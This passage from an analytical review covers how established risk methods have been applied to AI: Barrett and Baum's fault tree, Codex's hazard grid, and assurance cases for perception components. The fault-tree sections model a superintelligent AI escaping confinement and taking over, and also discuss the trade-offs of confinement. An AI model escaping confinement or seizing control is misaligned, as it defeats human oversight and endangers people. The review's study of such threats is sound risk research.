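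The paper is more useful on confinement, where Bostrom and Goertzel gave opposite advice. Strong confinement makes an escape less likely, but it may also make unsafe goals more likely by cutting the AI off from people who could teach it human values. In the invented example, suppose confinement lowers the probability of containment failure from 0.8 to 0.4 but raises that of unsafe goals from 0.8 to 0.95. The total falls to 0.16, instead of the 0.13 it would reach without the side effect. If a weaker scheme had the same side effect but lowered containment failure only to 0.7, the total would rise slightly, to 0.27. Baum and colleagues did not estimate the size of either effect, so they could not say how strong confinement should be.

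In a companion chapter, *Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development Process* (2017), Barrett and Baum argued in general terms that established risk methods could help avert a catastrophe from advanced AI.

### Did alignment researchers take it up?

Prominent writers on AI risk knew about the 2016 model, since Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Carl Shulman commented on a draft of it. The Future of Life Institute paid for part of the work, and Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Seth Baum*, lists a recommended grant of $100,000 for Baum's project on paths to superintelligence. Membership of the field depends on funding, publication and self-description, so Barrett and Baum belong to the population P2 is about.

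There is much less sign that others built on the model. Yampolskiy, who co-wrote the sequel on disagreement, had commented on the 2016 draft. So had Kaj Sotala, who soon took a different approach. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Sotala (2018) objected that most discussion assumed one story, in which a research group's AI becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over. Barrett and Baum's tree models that story. The chapter he was summarising, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, described many routes to disaster, some of which do not require superintelligence. A fault tree covering these routes would need a broader top event with a large OR gate beneath it.

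The alignment community later debated the same question without using a fault tree. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report, which treats catastrophe as requiring several conditions together, with a 2022 post in which Soares argued that any of several conditions could cause it. The page adds that both are simplifications, because a disaster might follow from two conditions together or from a third alone. Fault trees are designed to represent such combinations, and Soares had seen a draft of one six years before his post. The community supported the model and commented on it, but apparently did not adopt the method.

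### Is it still a thought experiment?

A sceptic could say that a fault tree for a machine nobody has designed is a thought experiment drawn as a diagram. Engineers who draw a fault tree for a reactor can inspect its valves, whereas Barrett and Baum took the events in their tree from books and papers. If those writers had all overlooked a route to disaster, the tree would lack it too.

Barrett and Baum anticipated a milder version of this objection, that superintelligence is too novel for established methods. They answered that its risks, like other technological risks, consist of events and conditions in which people interact with a technology they have developed. Engineers also analyse systems before they are built, as the Minuteman missile contract required.

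This is a good reason to think analysis need not wait for hardware, but it does not refute the sceptic's point. Before a missile is built, engineers have drawings, a fuel whose chemistry they understand, and components they can test, so they can correct the tree as the design develops. Barrett and Baum had none of these for superintelligence in 2016, which fits the timing explanation. They could check whether their conclusions followed from their assumptions, but they had no system to check the assumptions against.

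### AI risk modelling in 2026

Modellers can now examine powerful AI systems, but they still disagree about how. Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop of 22 experts and concentrated on cyberattacks, some cases of people losing control of AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They report no consensus on which type of diagram suits which AI risk. Like Khlaaf, they consider classical methods a poor fit for general-purpose models.

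Some of the problems they describe would have affected any attempt to quantify the 2016 tree. Most current risk models treat their parameters as independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. Ten parameters form 45 pairs that might be correlated, and Barrett and Baum's six conditions form 15. Validating the models is even harder, because the AI catastrophes in question have not happened and the models are meant to help prevent them, whereas an insurer can compare a flood model with records of past floods. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking single steps instead, for instance by comparing a model's estimate with the results of an experiment on how much AI helps novice hackers.

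They also recommend building several models of the same risk. Two models might give very different totals but still show that the same safeguard would help most, and that shared result may matter more to a decision than either total. Andrew Lohn, a co-author of the paper, is more doubtful about probabilities. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) points out that estimates of AI catastrophe have little empirical support and recommends other tools for handling uncertainty.

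Jackson and colleagues describe research on catastrophic AI risk as still mostly qualitative, and they do not cite the 2016 model among their 63 references. This fits the impression that the model had few successors, although one bibliography does not prove it.

The model belongs at level 3 because Barrett and Baum applied a real engineering method to an imagined system. The probabilities that Baum and colleagues added do not raise it to level 4.

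## OpenAI's hazard analysis of Codex

Barrett and Baum had no system to check their fault tree against. Five years later, a team at OpenAI analyzed the hazards of a system it could test, Codex. Codex was a GPT language model that the company had trained further on public code from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share software. It could write a short program from a description in English. It powered GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code while a programmer types. OpenAI also offered it through an API, which let other companies' software send requests to the model.

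*A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) is the strongest single counterexample to P2. The team belongs to the population that P2 is about. Pamela Mishkin, Joshua Achiam, Gretchen Krueger and Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI, as did Heidy Khlaaf when she did her part. (Achiam later complained publicly that his own community had rejected such practices.) Much of the paper explains how to analyse any model of this kind, which is why the title calls it a "framework", but the team also reports performing the analysis for a real product, the Codex API.

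### When the team did the work

The paper appeared in July 2022, but at least part of the analysis was a year older. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced Codex in July 2021 in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, and reported findings from the hazard analysis in prose, without scores. They judged that Codex did not materially lower the barrier to writing malware, and they cited a study in which fewer than 0.1 per cent of its outputs appeared to match code in the training data. But they also reported that Codex could produce racist text in code comments and insecure code that a qualified person ought to review before running.

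Khlaaf left OpenAI in 2021, according to AI Now Institute's *After OpenAI's Bots Went Rogue, Watchdogs Were Kept on a Short Leash*, so she must have done her share of the work by then.

GitHub released a technical preview of Copilot in late June 2021, about a week before the Codex paper came out, and OpenAI opened the Codex API to a limited group in August. The team therefore had findings early enough to affect the API launch, but it is unclear whether they had them before the Copilot preview. GitHub did not release Copilot to everyone until June 2022, so the analysis could still have changed the product for most of a year after the paper.

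### Why they tested capabilities first

OpenAI's team evaluated Codex's capabilities before assessing its risks, an order they admitted "may seem counter-intuitive". They explained that traditional risk assessments implicitly rely on knowledge of a system's abilities, limits and ways of failing, and that much of this knowledge did not yet exist for large language models. An engineer who analyses a train's brakes, by contrast, already knows roughly what the brakes can do.

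Khlaaf and colleagues graded the difficulty of the requests given to Codex, using criteria from formal specifications, the precise descriptions that engineers write for critical software. The criteria included how many variables Codex had to track at once, whether several processes had to run side by side without interfering, and how much of the design the request left open. Existing tests rated the code that a model produced. One common measure counts the independent paths through a program, which is a poor guide to how hard the request was.

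Codex could handle two or three interdependent variables but struggled with four or more. It never produced a correct solution when parallel processes had to coordinate. It did best on problems that fitted into a single function or module, so it could not have turned the requirements for an aircraft into software. It also called functions that did not exist.

The judgements were qualitative, and an expert had to interpret the outputs. Whether the code was right often depended on one word in the request, so the team could not be certain how proficient Codex was. They could still test an assumption about how likely a hazard was.

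### From hazard to decision

The team searched widely for hazards, listing six sources: the applications people might build, misalignment between the model's behaviour and the user's intentions, the design of the system and its documentation, law and regulation, defence and security, and economic and environmental effects. The analysis started from ways the system could do harm, including when it did exactly what the user asked, whereas an FMEA would have started from parts that can fail.

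They then defined four kinds of loss. "Direct harm" covers injury, property damage and human rights violations. The others are incitement or manipulation, discriminatory harm, and "consequential error", where false information leads people into mistakes that make their lives worse. A tool that claims to detect criminality from a person's face counts as a loss, but a wrong answer about whom a celebrity is dating does not.

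Each hazard gets a severity from 1 to 4 and a probability from A to E. The probability levels come from MIL-STD-882E, the 2012 edition of the US military's system safety standard. The team had to write new severity definitions, because the standard ones did not cover harms such as discrimination or radicalisation. Engineers often calculate risk as a product,

$$\text{risk}=\text{probability}\times\text{severity},$$

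but this needs numbers that nobody had for Codex. Khlaaf and colleagues combined the two ratings into a "hazard risk index" such as 2B and attached one of four decision rules to each combination. Laid out as a grid, the rules look like this:

| Severity | A: Frequent | B: Probable | C: Occasional | D: Remote | E: Improbable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Catastrophic (such as a death) | Stop | Stop | Stop | Upper management | Review |
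| 2. Critical (such as serious errors affecting many people) | Stop | Stop | Upper management | Upper management | Review |
| 3. Major (such as serious errors affecting a few people) | Stop | Upper management | Upper management | Review | Review |
| 4. Minor (no long-term harm) | Review | Review | Accept | Accept | Accept |

"Stop" is short for "Unacceptable; stop operations and rectify immediately." "Upper management" means the risk is undesirable and senior managers have to accept or reject it. "Review" means the risk is acceptable if management has reviewed it, and "Accept" means it is acceptable without review.

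The grid can give unwelcome results, and in 6 of its 20 cells the result is an order to stop. It also has two weaknesses, both in the severity scale. The first is that "catastrophic" includes direct harm, which is defined to include emotional injury, so on a literal reading one abusive message could rank with a death. Analysts would presumably use common sense, but they might then rate the same harm differently.

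The second weakness, which matters more to the alignment community, is that the worst severity category begins at a single death. A hazard that could kill one person therefore gets the same severity as one that could kill a million, and if either is "improbable", the risk is acceptable after a management review. Hendrycks and Mazeika argued in the same year that no level of reliability is good enough where a failure would be permanent, and this grid can't express that. The grid was reasonable for a code-writing assistant in 2021, but it would not have been much use for the catastrophe in Barrett and Baum's tree.

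### Three worked hazards

The published table has three rows, which the team called a simplified sample.

| Hazard | Score before controls | Some of the controls | Score after controls | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex writes code that encodes bias | 2B | Usage policies, blocked completions, better training data | 2C | Falls from "stop" to "upper management" |
| Codex adds more bugs to code that already has one | 2B | Security tools that check the code, targeted training, documentation | 2C | Falls from "stop" to "upper management" |
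| Somebody uses Codex to build weapons or other safety-critical systems | 1E | Limits on the number of requests and on helper functions | 3E | Stays at "review" |

In the row on bias, a programmer uses Codex to write software that classifies people by gender. Codex writes code that allows for only two genders, so the application misgenders its users. The team rated this as critical and probable, explaining that the distribution of the harm mattered as well as its severity. The controls lower the probability by one step, from "probable" to "occasional". This moves the hazard from 2B, where the rule is to stop operations, to 2C, where the company can continue if its upper management accepts the risk.

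In a table like this, the starting score describes the hazard before the listed controls, so it doesn't show that OpenAI ran a product its own analysts had called unacceptable. That depends on whether the controls were in place when people began to use Codex, which the paper doesn't establish.

Reducing the probability one more step, to 2D, would not change the decision either. Upper management would still have to decide on the bias hazard unless it became improbable, its severity fell to minor, or it became both less severe and less frequent.

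The row on bugs has the same scores, and Chen and colleagues had some experimental evidence for it. If a programmer's own code contained subtle mistakes, Codex might suggest code that looked good but was wrong, even though it was capable of better. A model that has learned to predict likely continuations of text will tend to continue bad code with bad code. Experiments with models of different sizes suggested that the problem would persist in larger ones and perhaps get worse. A more powerful version of Codex might therefore raise the score, whereas engineers can hope that the next version of an ordinary component will lower it.

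In the misuse row, someone gives Codex a high-level description of an aerospace or weapons system, and Codex successfully writes part of it. The severity is 1 because people might die. The probability is the clearest case of the capability evaluation determining a score. It is E because the evaluation had shown that Codex could handle only narrow, tightly specified tasks.

The second score, 3E, is odd. Limiting the number of requests should make misuse harder and therefore less likely, but the probability was already at the bottom of the scale. The severity fell instead, from catastrophic to major, and the row includes no explanation. Perhaps the team thought that a user who could obtain only small pieces of code would build something less dangerous, though a working weapon would still kill people. 1E and 3E both require a management review, so the change did not affect the decision. A reader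 who looked only at the scores would think that the controls had achieved more here than in the other two rows, where they did change the decision.

The misuse score also goes out of date quickly. If a better model made the hazard "remote" instead of "improbable", the score before controls would be 1D and would go to upper management. If the hazard became "occasional", the score would be 1C and the rule would be to stop. The team recognised this and listed continuous evaluation of Codex's capabilities as the way to verify the controls. They listed both continuous evaluation and red-teaming in the bias row, and red-teaming and human evaluation instead in the bugs row.

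### Controls and ALARP

The paper lists many more controls than the three rows do. The team divided them into measures that a developer might be able to take at once and measures that needed research or a great deal of money. Some of the immediate measures are small. For example, the system should not complete "f" as "female", but it may complete "fem" that way, because the programmer's intention is clearer. A short delay between suggestions might encourage programmers to read each one instead of "falling asleep at the wheel", as the team put it. A longer-term idea was to redesign the model so that its output followed the grammar of programming languages, which would let existing security tools check it more easily.

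The team did not rank the measures, because costs differ between systems. Instead, citing Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, they recommended choosing by a principle called ALARP, which says that the remaining risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". A developer who follows it compares the safety each further measure would add with the money, time and effort it would take. The delay between suggestions slows programmers only a little, so a developer would need a good reason to leave it out. The redesign is a research project, and its cost might well be out of proportion to the benefit.

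The grid rules out some risks altogether. ALARP requires the developer to keep reducing the others as long as the reductions are worth their cost, so a company could not simply get a hazard down to 2C and stop.

Applying the principle requires some idea of how much each measure reduces the risk, which Khlaaf and colleagues called "still an open question". This uncertainty affects the second score in every row, since 2C and 3E assume that the controls work. In other industries, engineers put numbers on such claims. Khlaaf and West reproduce a scale of "safety integrity levels", on which a protective function at the lowest level may fail up to 10 per cent of the times it is needed, and one at the highest no more than 0.01 per cent. Nobody had measured a comparable figure for Codex's content filters. The move from "probable" to "occasional" was therefore an expert judgement about the effect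 of largely untested measures.

The analysis still has some value. The Minuteman's engineers also had to judge hazards before they had a record of failures. But the scores are better evidence of which hazards worried the team than of how dangerous Codex was.

### Did anyone have to act on it?

Two of the three published hazards have a final rating of 2C, which requires upper management to accept or reject the risk. OpenAI's management should therefore have made that decision at least twice, and probably more often, since the paper omits most of the hazards for lack of space. But the paper doesn't name any manager who accepted a risk, date any such decision, or report which of the controls OpenAI adopted. Chen and colleagues likewise described broad categories of safeguards and cautioned that this was not a full account of any product's safety features. No public record seems to show that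 OpenAI or GitHub postponed, restricted or changed a release because of the analysis.

This null result is only weak evidence that the analysis had no effect, because companies rarely publish such decisions. The public knows how officials signed off the Nimrod's safety case only because 14 people died and Haddon-Cave investigated. Working inside the company also gave the team a chance to influence the launch, which few outside analysts would have had.

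OpenAI published risk documents for several later models, which makes it easier to investigate whether the company repeated the analysis for them. The best candidate for a repeat is DALL·E 2, which makes images from text. The reference list of *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) credits the model's "preview risks and limitations" document to five people, three of whom (Mishkin, Brundage and Krueger) had worked on the Codex analysis.

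OpenAI was more cautious with DALL·E 2 than it had been with GPT-3, its general language model from 2020. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, OpenAI gave vetted businesses access to GPT-3 while scholars were still studying biases that the company already knew about. Sandhini Agarwal of its policy team agreed in 2021 that this order might have to change. With DALL·E 2, outside researchers looked for problems before the release. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022) reports that the preview began with a limited number of trusted users, that the company used what it learned from them to improve its text filters, and that it would then admit up to 1,000 new users a week. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2*, the beta version followed in July.

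Limited access and filters are among the controls on the Codex list, so the analysis may have had some influence. But a company could also choose such obvious precautions without scoring any hazards. OpenAI does not appear to have published a table of severities, probabilities and decision rules for DALL·E 2.

The same seems to be true of GPT-4. The system card in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which describes the model's risks and safeguards, has something in common with the Codex analysis. OpenAI often looked at the whole system, including usage policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse, and compared an early version of the model with the version it launched. However, OpenAI said it was inspired by model cards and system cards, which come from AI research on documentation. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 system card* (2023) summarises that model's preparation as red-teaming by outside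 experts, evaluations of key risks, and mitigations.

OpenAI may have continued to use the format internally. If it stopped, the reason is unclear. The method may have depended on Khlaaf, the team's safety engineer, who had left before any of these later models came out. Or the company may have found it unsuitable for models with far more uses than Codex, which would support the timing explanation.

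The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) shows what the record missing for Codex might have looked like. By then the Preparedness Framework was in force, and it limited deployment to models rated "medium" or lower. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group recommended rating GPT-4o before safeguards as borderline medium for persuasion and low in the other three categories. The overall rating was medium because the Framework uses the highest category score. Readers can see who recommended the rating and which rule applied to it, which they cannot do for Codex. But the ratings cover only what a model can do in four areas of catastrophic risk, so they would not include biased code.

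### What Khlaaf concluded

Khlaaf has since sharply criticized how AI companies use safety engineering, beginning in March 2023 with a critique that included her own work on Codex. She wrote that it was unclear how to carry out the Codex framework across many applications, especially for general models such as GPT-3. She also found its hazard sources too general to help analysts identify hazards systematically. For instance, the source "Applications" doesn't specify what kinds of hazards to look for in an application.

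She proposed fixing this by having analysts describe each use more precisely, under five headings: the application, the people involved, the part of the system where the hazard arises, the protected characteristics of those affected (such as race or disability), and the assets at stake. Her example was a model that checks photographs of skin for cancer, but whose training data does not represent dark skin properly. An analyst using the Codex framework might have filed this under "system design". With the new headings, the analyst records human health as the application, training data as the source and race as the protected characteristic, and is more likely to notice that the model may miss cancers in patients with dark skin. This hazard scores 2B, the same as biased code.

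Khlaaf also wanted analysts to recalculate the scores after each set of safeguards and to repeat the process until they had eliminated all "undesirable" risk. If "undesirable" means the same as in the Codex grid, a system with a hazard at 2C would not yet be ready for deployment, and two of the three published rows would fail this test.

In the same paper, Khlaaf accused the AI community of confusing safety with alignment, which means that a system does what people intend. The Codex rows illustrate the difference. Codex fails at alignment when it adds bugs to a program, because the programmer doesn't want them. But when it helps somebody build a weapon, the danger is that it does what the user wants. An analyst who asked only whether the model followed its user's intentions would miss this second hazard. An alignment researcher could reply that the relevant intentions are those of the developer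 or of society, who do not want the weapon. Khlaaf answered that even a system with good intentions needs a risk assessment, because meeting a well-meant specification can cause harm.

Her view that such work was rare bears directly on P2. She wrote that there had been "little work" in the AI community to adapt the more general techniques of system safety and software safety, and she cited only three examples: Dobbe's chapter, the Codex analysis, and a 2015 adaptation of HAZOP to computer vision. That count is far too low for the assurance community, given the 28 early STPA papers in the survey by Qi and colleagues, but it may be about right for the alignment community and the AI companies. The HAZOP work concerned test data, and of the three examples only the Codex analysis examined an AI company's product.

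Two years later Khlaaf and West found a more basic fault. They listed both the Codex paper and Khlaaf's 2023 report among works that had tried to bring safety practices to AI without establishing how much risk society is willing to accept. The Codex grid does mark some risks as unacceptable, but they meant that OpenAI should not have been the one to decide. They relied on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped to found risk analysis. Starr held that in a democracy technologists should only estimate the risk, and society should decide what to tolerate. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, a number that the public and its representatives could debate. In the Codex analysis, OpenAI's staff estimated the risks, and the grid left decisions about the undesirable ones to OpenAI's upper management.

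This is a serious objection to how a company uses a hazard analysis, but it would apply even to a perfect one, so it does not show that the Codex team failed to do the work. Khlaaf and West themselves cite the Codex paper as an example of how systematic safety thinking can make capability evaluations more constructive. They object that companies have since let such evaluations replace the rest of the assessment. For Codex, the evaluation was a preliminary step that helped analysts judge how likely each hazard was. Khlaaf and West argue that in the later frameworks, broad claims about capabilities have replaced hazards in a particular setting.

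By September 2026 Khlaaf was chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation that is often critical of the industry. The institute lists two press comments she made that month. In one she said that AI companies often ignore established safety and security protocols from other industries, and in the other she called it a conflict of interest for companies to report on the risks of their own products. She speaks as an advocate and has not worked at OpenAI since 2021, so she is a more reliable source on the Codex analysis than on what the company did afterwards.

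Her point about self-reporting applies to the Codex analysis too. OpenAI's own staff chose the hazards, scored them and selected the three rows that the public can see. A 2021 study by Hammond Pearce and colleagues found that Copilot suggested vulnerable code, which gives some outside confirmation of one hazard. But nobody outside the company can check whether the full list was complete or whether the other scores were reasonable.

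The Codex analysis belongs at level 4 because the team applied a recognised method to a system that OpenAI was preparing to release or had already released. It includes the kind of decision rules that level 5 requires, but there is no public evidence that anyone had to follow them.

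## Assurance cases for machine learning before 2023

OpenAI's table for Codex recorded that a set of controls would make biased code "occasional" instead of "probable", but it did not give reasons to believe this. Safety engineers set out such reasons in an assurance case. When OpenAI introduced Codex in 2021, engineers had been working on assurance cases for machine learning for about four years.

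### How an assurance case works

*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) quotes an international standard that defines an assurance case as a "reasoned, auditable artefact". The case supports a claim about a system with an argument, evidence and explicit assumptions. It also specifies the system's context, because a system can be safe in one place and dangerous in another. Engineers usually draw the case as a diagram, with the main claim at the top, sub-claims below it and evidence at the bottom.

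A small assurance case for the imaginary model that ranks patients in the order a doctor should see them could look like this. The context is adult patients in one hospital's emergency department, where a nurse sees the model's ranking and can change it. The main claim is that the model will make fewer than 1 in 1,000 urgent patients wait too long, a rate the hospital has agreed to accept. Three sub-claims support it.

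| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The team has found the ways in which a wrong ranking could delay an urgent patient | A hazard table that doctors and nurses have reviewed |
| The model ranks fewer than 1 in 500 urgent patients too low | Tests on past patients' records |
| Nurses correct at least half of these mistakes in time | A trial with nurses |

The argument links the sub-claims to the main claim. If the model misplaces fewer than 1 in 500 patients and nurses correct half of those errors, fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients remain misplaced. The argument also assumes that next year's patients will resemble those in the records, an assumption the table leaves out. If the records come from a summer and the hospital starts using the model during a flu epidemic, the test results may be a poor guide to its error rate.

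To make such gaps harder to miss, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) proposed in *Assurance 2.0* that each step should be deductive, so that the sub-claims together guarantee the claim above them, and that analysts should explicitly consider counterclaims. The hospital's team would then have to add the resemblance between patients as a fourth sub-claim and find evidence for it. In a later paper, they named complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards in assurance, which fits Haddon-Cave's findings on the Nimrod's safety case.

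### Self-driving cars, 2017 to 2022

One early assurance case for machine learning, presented in *Making the Case for Safety of Machine Learning in Highly Automated Driving* (Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann, 2017), covered a neural network that finds objects in camera images so that a self-driving car can avoid them. Its main claim was that the remaining risk from "functional insufficiencies" in object detection is acceptable. A functional insufficiency means that the function is not good enough even though nothing has broken, for example because the training data included too few children.

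They divided this claim by the possible causes of an insufficiency, which gave five sub-claims:

- The training data reflect the environment in which the car will drive.
- The network still works when that environment changes.
- It behaves consistently across critical situations.
- It tolerates differences between the computers used for training and the one in the car.
- It tolerates changes to the rest of the car, such as a new camera lens.

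The second sub-claim concerns distributional shift, for which Burton and colleagues cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. That paper presented distributional shift as a research topic, but in the assurance case an engineer would have to support the sub-claim with evidence before the car went on the road.

Burton and colleagues left the numerical values in their requirements unspecified. A typical requirement was to locate a person from a distance of X1, with a lateral accuracy of X2 and a false negative rate of X3. They warned that their example was not a comprehensive safety case. Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019), from the car supplier Bosch and the University of York, later asked how evidence about a network's performance could support such a case.

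Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, wrote down what the evidence has to show. Suppose engineers have stated their assumptions $A$ about the car's surroundings and a guarantee $G$ that the network must meet. The network is acceptably safe if

$$P(G\mid A)\ge AC,$$

where $AC$ is the lowest acceptable probability of meeting the guarantee. Nobody can calculate the left-hand side exactly, because nobody knows how often each situation will occur on the road. Engineers measure a failure rate on a sample instead and infer the rest, which Burton called a "leap of faith" that they should make as small as possible. This is some way from the deductive steps that Bloomfield and Rushby wanted.

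To make that leap smaller, Burton combined four kinds of evidence: the measured failure rate, tests for particular weaknesses, safeguards that operate while the car is driving, and measures taken during design. A failure rate alone can mislead because it doesn't show how the failures are distributed. A network that misses a pedestrian in every tenth image has the same failure rate as one that misses her in ten consecutive images out of a hundred, but the first probably detects her in time and the second may not.

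Burton's example was pedestrian detection, which he analysed in a table modelled on FMEA. For each type of error, the table lists an underlying weakness, its cause, possible measures and a way to check them. When the network falsely detects pedestrians because the surroundings have changed, the table lists only a detector for unfamiliar images and no remedy at the design stage.

### Templates, guidance and a standard

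Other researchers tried to develop arguments that teams could reuse instead of inventing their own. Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues proposed an initial framework for safety cases in *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance* (2019) and developed it in more detail in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021).

In 2020 the American safety organisation UL published UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars. It requires a safety case and specifies what the case must address, but it does not set a minimum level of safety.

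*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), from the University of York, came closest to step-by-step instructions. It combines reusable patterns of argument with a six-stage process for producing the evidence. The stages run in parallel with the development of the model and produce 34 pieces of documentation. Developers have to justify, for instance, that their data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.

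*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies this process to the machine-learning component of SMIRK, an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians. SMIRK was a demonstrator that ran in a simulator, so no member of the public depended on the result, but its developers carried out the process instead of only describing it.

The York process has limits that matter for language models. According to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), it covers models that learn from labelled examples before release, and its safety requirements always concern performance and robustness. A chatbot that gave correct and robust answers to someone planning a poisoning would meet both kinds of requirement. Frequent updates are also a problem because changing a learned component can invalidate an accepted assurance case, as Erfan Asaadi, Ewen Denney and Ganesh Pai pointed out in *Quantifying Assurance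 in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020).

### The numbers for a stop-sign recogniser

Kläs and colleagues, from the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering in Germany, showed how to use numbers in such an argument. Their example is a component that detects stop signs in camera images. The dangerous error is to miss a sign without warning the rest of the car. The claim is that this happens for at most 1 in 500 images that contain a stop sign, with 99.99 per cent statistical confidence. The numbers are illustrative.

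The simplest evidence is a test on 100,000 images of stop signs. A component that failed at exactly the permitted rate would miss about 200 of them. For testers to be 99.99 per cent confident that a component's true failure rate is no higher than permitted, it must miss fewer than 149.

This assumes that people use the component only where the test images came from, public roads in Germany. But a driver might cross into France, or the authorities might redesign the sign. Nobody can test every such situation, so Kläs and colleagues assumed the worst, that the component always fails outside its intended scope. On the other hand, a monitor in the car may notice some doubtful results and warn the system. Together these give

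$$p\le f(1-o-d)+o,$$

where $p$ is the probability of a dangerous error, $f$ the highest failure rate consistent with the test, $o$ the share of use outside the scope and $d$ the share of failures that the monitor catches. (Strictly, the bracket should be $(1-o)(1-d)$, but with these numbers the difference is negligible.)

If $o$ is 0.0005 and there is no monitor, $f$ can be at most 0.0015. In the example, the monitor catches 85 of about 200 failures, or 42 per cent. Because the sample of failures is so small, Kläs and colleagues could claim only 30 per cent at their confidence level, which raises the limit on $f$ to 0.0021. Satellite positioning also helps, because the car can use it to detect when it has left Germany.

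Some images may be mislabeled. If 1 label in 1,000 is wrong, and each wrong label might hide a miss, the permitted rate falls by 0.001 in every case.

| What the argument includes | Highest failure rate allowed in testing | The same, with 1 label in 1,000 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |
| Use outside the scope as well | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |
| A monitor that catches 30 per cent of failures as well | 0.0021 | 0.0011 |
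| A position check as well | 0.0025 | 0.0015 |

With tests only, the wrong labels reduce the permitted number of misses from 148 to 63. A developer struggling to meet the target might therefore gain more by checking labels than by improving the network. The monitor example also has a problem, because its component would still narrowly fail. By the same statistics, 200 misses in 100,000 images are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.0026.

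The weakest number is probably $o$. Kläs and colleagues expected developers to estimate it from data on past journeys and expert opinion, because statistics alone would not usually be enough. They also kept a second argument for cases where the numerical target is easy to meet, which is that the developers have reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable (ALARP).

### From an underwater vehicle to its camera

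The stop-sign example starts from a target that somebody else has set. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), Dong, Huang and colleagues tried to derive the target from the safety of a whole machine, an underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and power cables. The Liverpool researchers also analysed this kind of vehicle with HAZOP.

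The assurance case's main claim is that the vehicle is acceptably safe. Because "acceptably safe" is vague, the paper replaces this with the claim that the vehicle meets all its safety requirements, and adds a side-claim that meeting them is enough. Some of the requirements come from a HAZOP, which found, among other things, that the vehicle might mistake one object for another and come too close to a pipeline. The paper then puts the loss of a safe distance at the top of a fault tree, with a misclassified image among the basic events. Given a tolerable probability for the top event, an engineer can work down the tree to find the error rate allowed for the camera's classifier.

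The next step is to estimate how often it is wrong in use. Dong and colleagues divide the possible images into small cells and calculate

$$\lambda=\sum_i w_i\lambda_i,$$

where $w_i$ is the probability that the next image falls in cell $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the error rate there. As an invented example with just two cells, suppose the vehicle spends 90 per cent of its time in clear water, where the classifier is wrong 1 per cent of the time, and the rest in murky water, where it is wrong 20 per cent of the time. The overall error rate is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 2.9 per cent. A plain average of the two rates would give 10.5 per cent.

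Dong and colleagues first tried the method on artificial data, points on a square that they divided into 62,500 cells. The classifier had an error rate of 1.8 per cent in an ordinary test, but the new method estimated it at 0.49 per cent. An assessor should question that difference, because where a cell contained no labelled data, they took the classifier's own most common answer as the truth. If a classifier is consistently wrong throughout such a cell, the method records no errors there. They acknowledged that this is a strong assumption for a model that performs very badly in some regions.

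Their 97.5 per cent upper bound of 0.004899 also looks wrong. They report a variance of 0.000004, for which their formula gives a bound of about 0.0088. The published bound is correct only if 0.000004 is the standard deviation.

The larger gap is at the top of the argument, which needs a tolerable probability of an accident. Dong and colleagues suggested matching human divers or the operators of remotely controlled vehicles, but noted that data on their performance may be lacking. Without that figure, the fault tree can't be used to derive lower-level targets. They also developed the argument only for classification, and left out whether the vehicle locates, tracks and detects objects in time.

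They tested the underwater vehicle in a simulator and also ran a real wheeled robot that recognised traffic signs. A training method meant to make the robot's classifier robust reduced the classifier's average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, which could have made the robot less reliable overall.

### Was there one for a language model?

Almost all of this work concerned machines that move, and usually the component that interprets camera images. The main exception is *Ethical Assurance* (2021), which extends assurance cases from safety to ethical goals for "data-driven technologies" in general.

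None of these works contains an assurance case for a language model or for advanced general AI. Two of them review earlier assurance cases, and neither mentions one for such a system. Kläs and colleagues discuss arguments for driving, aviation and neural networks in general, and Dong and colleagues also cover industrial systems. The two reviews are reasonable evidence that such a case was not well known among assurance researchers. However, one may have been proposed on an alignment forum or inside a company, and neither group of reviewers was looking for one.

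### A general-purpose model has no defined use

An assurance case needs a stated context, and a general-purpose model does not have one. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, explain this difficulty by describing the eight steps engineers follow to develop a critical system, such as an autopilot. Engineers describe the environment, state what the system must do, analyse the hazards, write safety requirements, and check that these cover the hazards. They then specify how the system will work, verify it, and assemble the assurance case.

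Machine learning makes specification and verification difficult, because nobody knows in detail how a learned model works. A foundation model (a general model that other developers build into their products) makes the first five steps difficult too, because its developer doesn't know what those products will be. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the US aviation regulator certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, but does not certify software separately from the aircraft that will use it.

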